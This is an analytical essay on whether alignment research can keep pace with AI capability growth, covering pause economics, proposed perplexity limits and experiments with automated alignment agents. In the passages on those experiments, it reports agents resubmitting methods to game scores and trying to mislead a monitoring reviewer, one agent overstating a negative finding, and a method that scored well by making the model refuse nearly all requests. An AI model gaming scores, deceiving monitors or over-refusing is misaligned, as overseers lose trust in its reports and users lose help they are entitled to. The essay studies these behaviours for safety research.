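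| Alignment effort | Units of progress a year | Years needed | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present level | 5 | 8 | 4 years |
| Doubled | 7.1 | 5.7 | 1.7 years |
| Quadrupled | 10 | 4 | None |

By this measure, Anthropic's six-week delay would add about 0.6 units. If the work can be done in parallel, combining more effort with some delay is less demanding for everyone than relying on either alone. A delay is necessary even with the quadrupled budget if more than four years of the work must be done in sequence.

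The deadline can also move closer. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If all developers sped up twofold, the four years in the example would become two. Alignment would then have to progress four times as fast, which would take 16 times the effort.

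One objection to delay is that alignment research may need better AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but present this objection fairly. Findings from weak models may not apply to stronger ones, and stronger models could do some of the alignment research. If so, a pause would slow alignment as well as capabilities, and each extra year would bring less alignment progress than the table assumes.

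The timing of a pause matters because it affects which models safety researchers can study. Stopping in 2019 would have left them with models that could barely write a coherent page. Today's models are much more informative, and companies are still learning about their behavior months after training them. A company can also hold back its next model while its safety researchers study the current one.

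Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in a personal capacity in March 2026. He thinks society should build the means to slow AI development even before anyone is sure it will need them. Researchers need time even if AI systems do most of the work. He also expects the first few years of a delay to help the most, because researchers would begin with the easiest improvements.

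During a delay, however, people keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and other disasters remain possible. Carlsmith assumes that an average person has a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and that there is a 0.1% chance each year that something other than AI permanently ruins civilisation's future. Very roughly, another year of delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than it adds to these other risks.

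Suppose that risk starts at 20%, the first year of delay cuts it by 8 percentage points, and each later year cuts it by half as much as the year before. Someone who cared only about people alive today would wait four years, because a fifth would cut the risk by only 0.5 points, while someone who cared only about the long-term future would wait seven. Neither would require proof of perfect safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the interests of people now alive justify a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith gives future generations more weight and is open to a longer delay.

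These calculations assume that everyone stops. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow improvements in algorithms, since that research also uses a lot of chips, but AI help could speed them up. Carlsmith concludes that countries could probably enforce limits on large collections of chips for a few years, but he doubts that they could stop algorithms from improving for decades without frightening levels of surveillance.

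According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of an AI race think a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Carlsmith thinks this may be wrong when the danger is extinction. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% risk of extinction, or 60% if its rival gets there first. If both go slowly, the risk is 10%. A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too, but if its rival waits, racing raises its own risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. Each side could then prefer to wait, as long as it trusts the other to do the same. He admits that a leader who doesn't believe in the danger would race anyway.

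Carlsmith is just as worried that restraint could work badly, by concentrating control of AI in one country or project or by letting authoritarian governments catch up. Deciding when development can safely resume is also difficult, because inspectors would need to see each side's most valuable secrets. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* suggests that the most important factor may be how long people have between roughly understanding how to build AGI and facing strong superintelligence. Keeping actual systems close to what is technically possible might lengthen that period. If developers stopped building while chips and algorithms kept improving, the next systems could be suddenly much more capable, with fewer correctable failures along the way.

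Some advocates of a pause would give up on technical alignment research and put all effort into an international ban. Carlsmith disagrees, and the model is consistent with his view in one respect, since a pause with no alignment research produces no alignment progress in it. Such a pause could still be useful if the time went to something else. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, would like to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expects enhancement to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains, longer than he thinks a pause would last.

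### A shared limit on development

Delay is easier to organise if developers agree in advance on when it should start and what would end it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed common limits on how far companies develop their models. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring.

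Pachocki would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after the first stage of training. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured on a collection of its own code that it keeps out of the training data.

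GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to recognise tests more often and current auditing methods to work less well.

That range may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The new rate is based on less than a year of data, so it could easily change. OpenAI attributes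 most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation.

Pachocki thinks AI could bring a burst of fundamental advances in this kind of training as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to make the full acceleration safe. So, like Amodei, he doesn't think shifting resources to alignment would be enough unless capability work also slowed.

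Perplexity has an advantage over limits on computing power because it reflects the improvement when a developer learns to train a better model with the same chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure among several. But Pachocki acknowledges that it doesn't reflect advances made after the first stage of training. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without changing its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous system.

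Comparing companies is also hard. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's, which makes each fragment easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total uncertainty of 400 units. If one divides the page into 400 fragments and the other into 500, they score 1.0 and 0.8 per fragment, so the second seems much closer to the limit. Dividing the total by the number of letters would fix this, but companies would still have to agree on which text to use. Pachocki chose OpenAI's private code, which rivals can't test their models on.

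Pachocki also gave neither a first limit nor a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The limit is the most important number in the proposal. Altman endorsed the idea, but President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI, and a company that ignored a voluntary limit would gain an advantage over those that kept to it.

A binding limit on AI training would give companies more reason to fund alignment research. At present, when a company pays for better monitoring, much of the benefit goes to others. If nobody could train the next model until monitoring had improved, every developer would want that research finished. Each would also want the standard to be easy to meet, so someone other than the developers would have to decide whether they had met it.

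## Whether AI systems can do the missing research

Universities can't train tens of thousands of alignment researchers in a few years. If AI models can do alignment research, a company could instead start thousands of copies of one in an afternoon. The field's main shortage would then be computing power, which managers can move between projects almost at once. On the priorities view, the remedy would be a decision a company could make this week.

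AI labour is also getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a steady budget would buy 64 times as much of the same work after three years. Even at an elasticity of one half, yearly progress would then be eight times as fast. But capabilities researchers get the same discount, so the effect on the gap depends heavily on which kind of research AI systems do better.

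### Leike's plan

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. His plan goes roughly like this:

1. Train a model that is as good at alignment research as the people who do it now.
2. Align this model well enough that people trust it with the research, ideally more than they trust themselves. They can check its work because it is no cleverer than they are and the subject is their own.
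3. Run many copies of it on the open problems in alignment.
4. Use what they find to align stronger systems, and eventually a superintelligence.

The last step depends on Leike's stated assumption that if human researchers could solve the problem, a model as good as they are can too. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a similar plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Each generation of AI agents gathers evidence that the next one is safe, and the next one then takes over the research. An error early in this process could undermine every later step.

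Leike thinks the first step is close. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts. Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 had also passed the brainstorming interview that the team uses to test research ideas. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If output is proportional to staff, the tools were making each person at least 11% to 33% more productive, which is useful but far short of an automated researcher.

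### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

AI agents soon began to do safety research themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that agents did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

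The broadest test came in August, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten failures to fix. These included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and power seeking. The work was part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model that showed it clearly. Then:

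1. Four agents read the literature and wrote a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Five research agents, working in parallel, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring agent read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The research agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
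5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it.
6. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

The score was the share of the safety gap that a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks:

*share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)*

Suppose a method raises one benchmark from 40 to 70 out of 100, another from 60 to 92, and a third from 50 to 60. It closes 50%, 80% and 20% of the gaps to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined such figures with a geometric mean, which here gives 43%. If the third benchmark hadn't improved, the result would have been zero, so an agent couldn't score well by improving one benchmark and ignoring the others.

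The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods held up in nearly all automated audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each person had published on the failure they addressed. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost about $130, plus the chips for training, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours. But the people and the agents worked under very different conditions.

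| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Up to 8 hours per idea |
| Attempts per failure | About 150 scored methods | About 4 ideas on average |
| Could see results and try again | Yes | No |
| Cost per hour | About $4 per agent | $150 per person |

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, and they add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas. Researchers improve their ideas mainly by running experiments and correcting them, so those who can't do this are at a disadvantage. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the top one would look about 13 points better than it was.

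The headline result on deception should be read with similar care. Anthropic reports that the AI agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but the 85% is what the agents' search reached, averaged over several runs, while the 20% is the average of six human ideas, good and bad. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the human proposal closed between 60% and 70% of the gap. The two methods shared a core idea, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

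### What people still had to supply

The agents needed good tests, which people had chosen and checked. In one trial, Chen and colleagues scored the agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Agents could also score well on a single jailbreak test by making the model refuse nearly everything. A separate check disqualified one such model, which complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

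For all ten failures, the methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, by about 10 to 12 points in half of the cases. The checks used so few test questions that a method could pass unless the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. Following instructions is close to what alignment means, so the agents may have repaired one part of it while damaging another. Chen and colleagues called the version on Anthropic's blog *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's narrower title fits the results better.

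A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three attempts for the failure it was meant to fix. The monitor could find the cheating because the agents usually wrote down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models may not.

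Leike's plan depends most on the final experiment, in which a weaker model aligned a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. But the stronger model scored only slightly higher than Sonnet on a general capabilities index, 158 to 156. Sonnet could also practise on the type of audit that produced the final score, and Anthropic's normal training has to deal with far more than the ten failures in this experiment. The experiment shows that one small step in the chain, from a model to a slightly stronger one, can work on familiar problems.

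### When the question is open

In July, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, which bears on alignment, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. The agents had six days and $3,000 of AI use for each question, as well as chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

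The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote two complete papers. But the authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible ideas, some close to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. In the work on personas, the agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

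In the work on changed data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The same mistake would be dangerous in alignment, where an agent might try six ways of finding a hidden aim in a new model, find nothing, and report that the model had none.

The sample was only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also say that some of them were already sceptical of runaway AI progress. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems, except that this agent spent its whole AI budget in just over two days. Companies have since released stronger models.

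Still, both this study and the one by Chen and colleagues relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in ability don't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The agents in August could see a score after every attempt, while those in July had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and did so badly.

### Why automation could widen the gap

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of whether models that help build their successors can help alignment researchers as much. Defenders of the structural view have reason to doubt that they can, because capability research is easier to score and its researchers can recover from failures.

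If that makes capability research easier to automate, AI systems that are better at research will widen the gap. Suppose the two fields are advancing in step, and automation makes capability research ten times as fast and alignment research three times as fast. After a year, alignment would be behind by seven years of work at the old pace.

Carlsmith, who wrote an essay in 2025 on whether people can safely automate alignment research, thinks it very possible that capability research is inherently easier to automate. He still supports trying to automate alignment research, but he considers restraint in developing capabilities extremely important even if the attempt succeeds.

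Chen and colleagues have a similar worry, despite their results. Their agents could test a method in half an hour, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each trial took five days, five agents working in parallel would need 150 days to run the 150 trials they can now finish in about two days. Alignment would keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability.

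### Mistakes that copies share

Automated research could also go wrong without anybody noticing. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect a problem with the final judgement of whether the next model is safe, even if the agents mean well. No experiment measures safety directly, so somebody has to decide how much each piece of evidence proves and how the pieces fit together.

Suppose ten studies all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false in a way that makes every study's conclusion wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 5%, about half a million times as high.

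Copies of one model have the same weights and training data. Human researchers also share assumptions, but they differ in training and temperament, and rivals are eager to find each other's mistakes. In a comment on Leike's essay, one reader argued that science corrects itself largely because of this human variety, and that a field run by closely related models would lose it. The reader added that checking a few important decisions would not fix this, since a researcher makes dozens of small judgements just in writing an experiment's code and choosing what to plot.

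Training on human ratings may also leave in place the mistakes that people tend to miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect some mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers wouldn't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

The August experiment gives some evidence that AI systems doing research think alike. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues also started five agents from five different human ideas. At first the agents' methods were about as varied as if they had been spread evenly over nearly four of the eight known families. Within about 20 attempts they were no more varied than other teams' methods, and in the second half of the run their variety was equivalent to little more than one family. This didn't lower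 the scores, because the dominant method worked. On a question without a score, the same tendency could lead a whole field to the same wrong answer.

### What measurement and replication can fix

Leike first replies that researchers can already measure progress in many areas. When a weak model supervises a strong one, they can measure how much of the performance lost to weak supervision a method recovers. They can score a production model with automated audits, and a monitoring system by having other models try to evade it. Agents can now work on all of these. But the measures stop being useful over time, and somebody has to notice and build new ones.

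He also suggests letting models try many things, filtering the results, and having them replicate the most interesting findings many times. Replication works well against luck, and it would expose most of the cheating in the August study, since a lucky score seldom survives five more runs. But replication by copies of the same model does little to catch a mistake they all make.

Using models from several companies would help only in part, because they learn from much of the same text. Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct check, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. If the reviewers found 95 of 100 planted errors, people would have some idea how far to trust them. Natural errors might be harder to find than planted ones, so the estimate could be too favourable, but it would still be better than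 none. A public funder could pay for this work today.

Leike also says that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small part of his team's time. If they take 5%, automating everything else could make the team up to 20 times as fast. But this estimate assumes that those decisions will keep taking so little time, even though agents would be producing 20 times as many results for people to judge.

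### Who gets the AI labour

Even if AI systems can do alignment research, someone has to assign them to it. The chips that run AI alignment researchers could run AI capability researchers instead, which would probably bring in more revenue. Computing power is easy to move to alignment, but it is just as easy to take back. A company could give a tenth of its chips to alignment and withdraw them within days, whereas it would have to retrain or dismiss human specialists. OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment team but reportedly did not deliver what it had promised.

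Some of the work is cheap. At $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for 48 hours on each of the ten failures costs less than $10,000, not counting the chips for training. Companies will probably pay for that without changing their priorities, especially where customers dislike the failure. They have less reason to pay for experiments that last weeks, tests of failures nobody has seen yet, or a rival's model to check their safety arguments for flaws. A rule could reserve some AI labour for this work, as Anthropic's 14-day head start for safety researchers already does on a small scale.

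How much labour would be enough depends on the "difficulty ratio" that nobody could supply in the exchange under Soares's essay. Suppose alignment and capability research got equal amounts of AI labour. If alignment then advanced at only a third of the speed it needed to keep up with capabilities, the difficulty ratio would be 3. If it advanced three times as fast as it needed to, the ratio would be one third. With the same elasticity λ for both kinds of research, alignment keeps up when:

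*alignment's share ÷ capabilities' share = (difficulty ratio)^(1/λ)*

| Difficulty ratio | Alignment's share if λ is 1 | Alignment's share if λ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (optimistic) | 25% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 (pessimistic) | 75% | 90% |
| 10 (very pessimistic) | 91% | 99% |

These ratios are invented, and the shares would keep the gap from growing but not close it. Even so, the lowest share in the table is five to ten times the share of computing power that the Superalignment team reportedly got. A company might agree to give safety research a tenth of its AI research labour, which would be enough if optimists are right about the difficulty ratio, but if pessimists are right it would have to give nine tenths and stop most of its capability research.

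The table also assumes that AI labour can replace people in all of the research. If people have to do 40% of alignment research themselves, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from AI to 2.5 times. Once capability research speeds up by more than that, giving alignment a larger share no longer helps it keep pace. Companies would have to hold capability research to 2.5 times its old speed, even if that left some of their chips idle.
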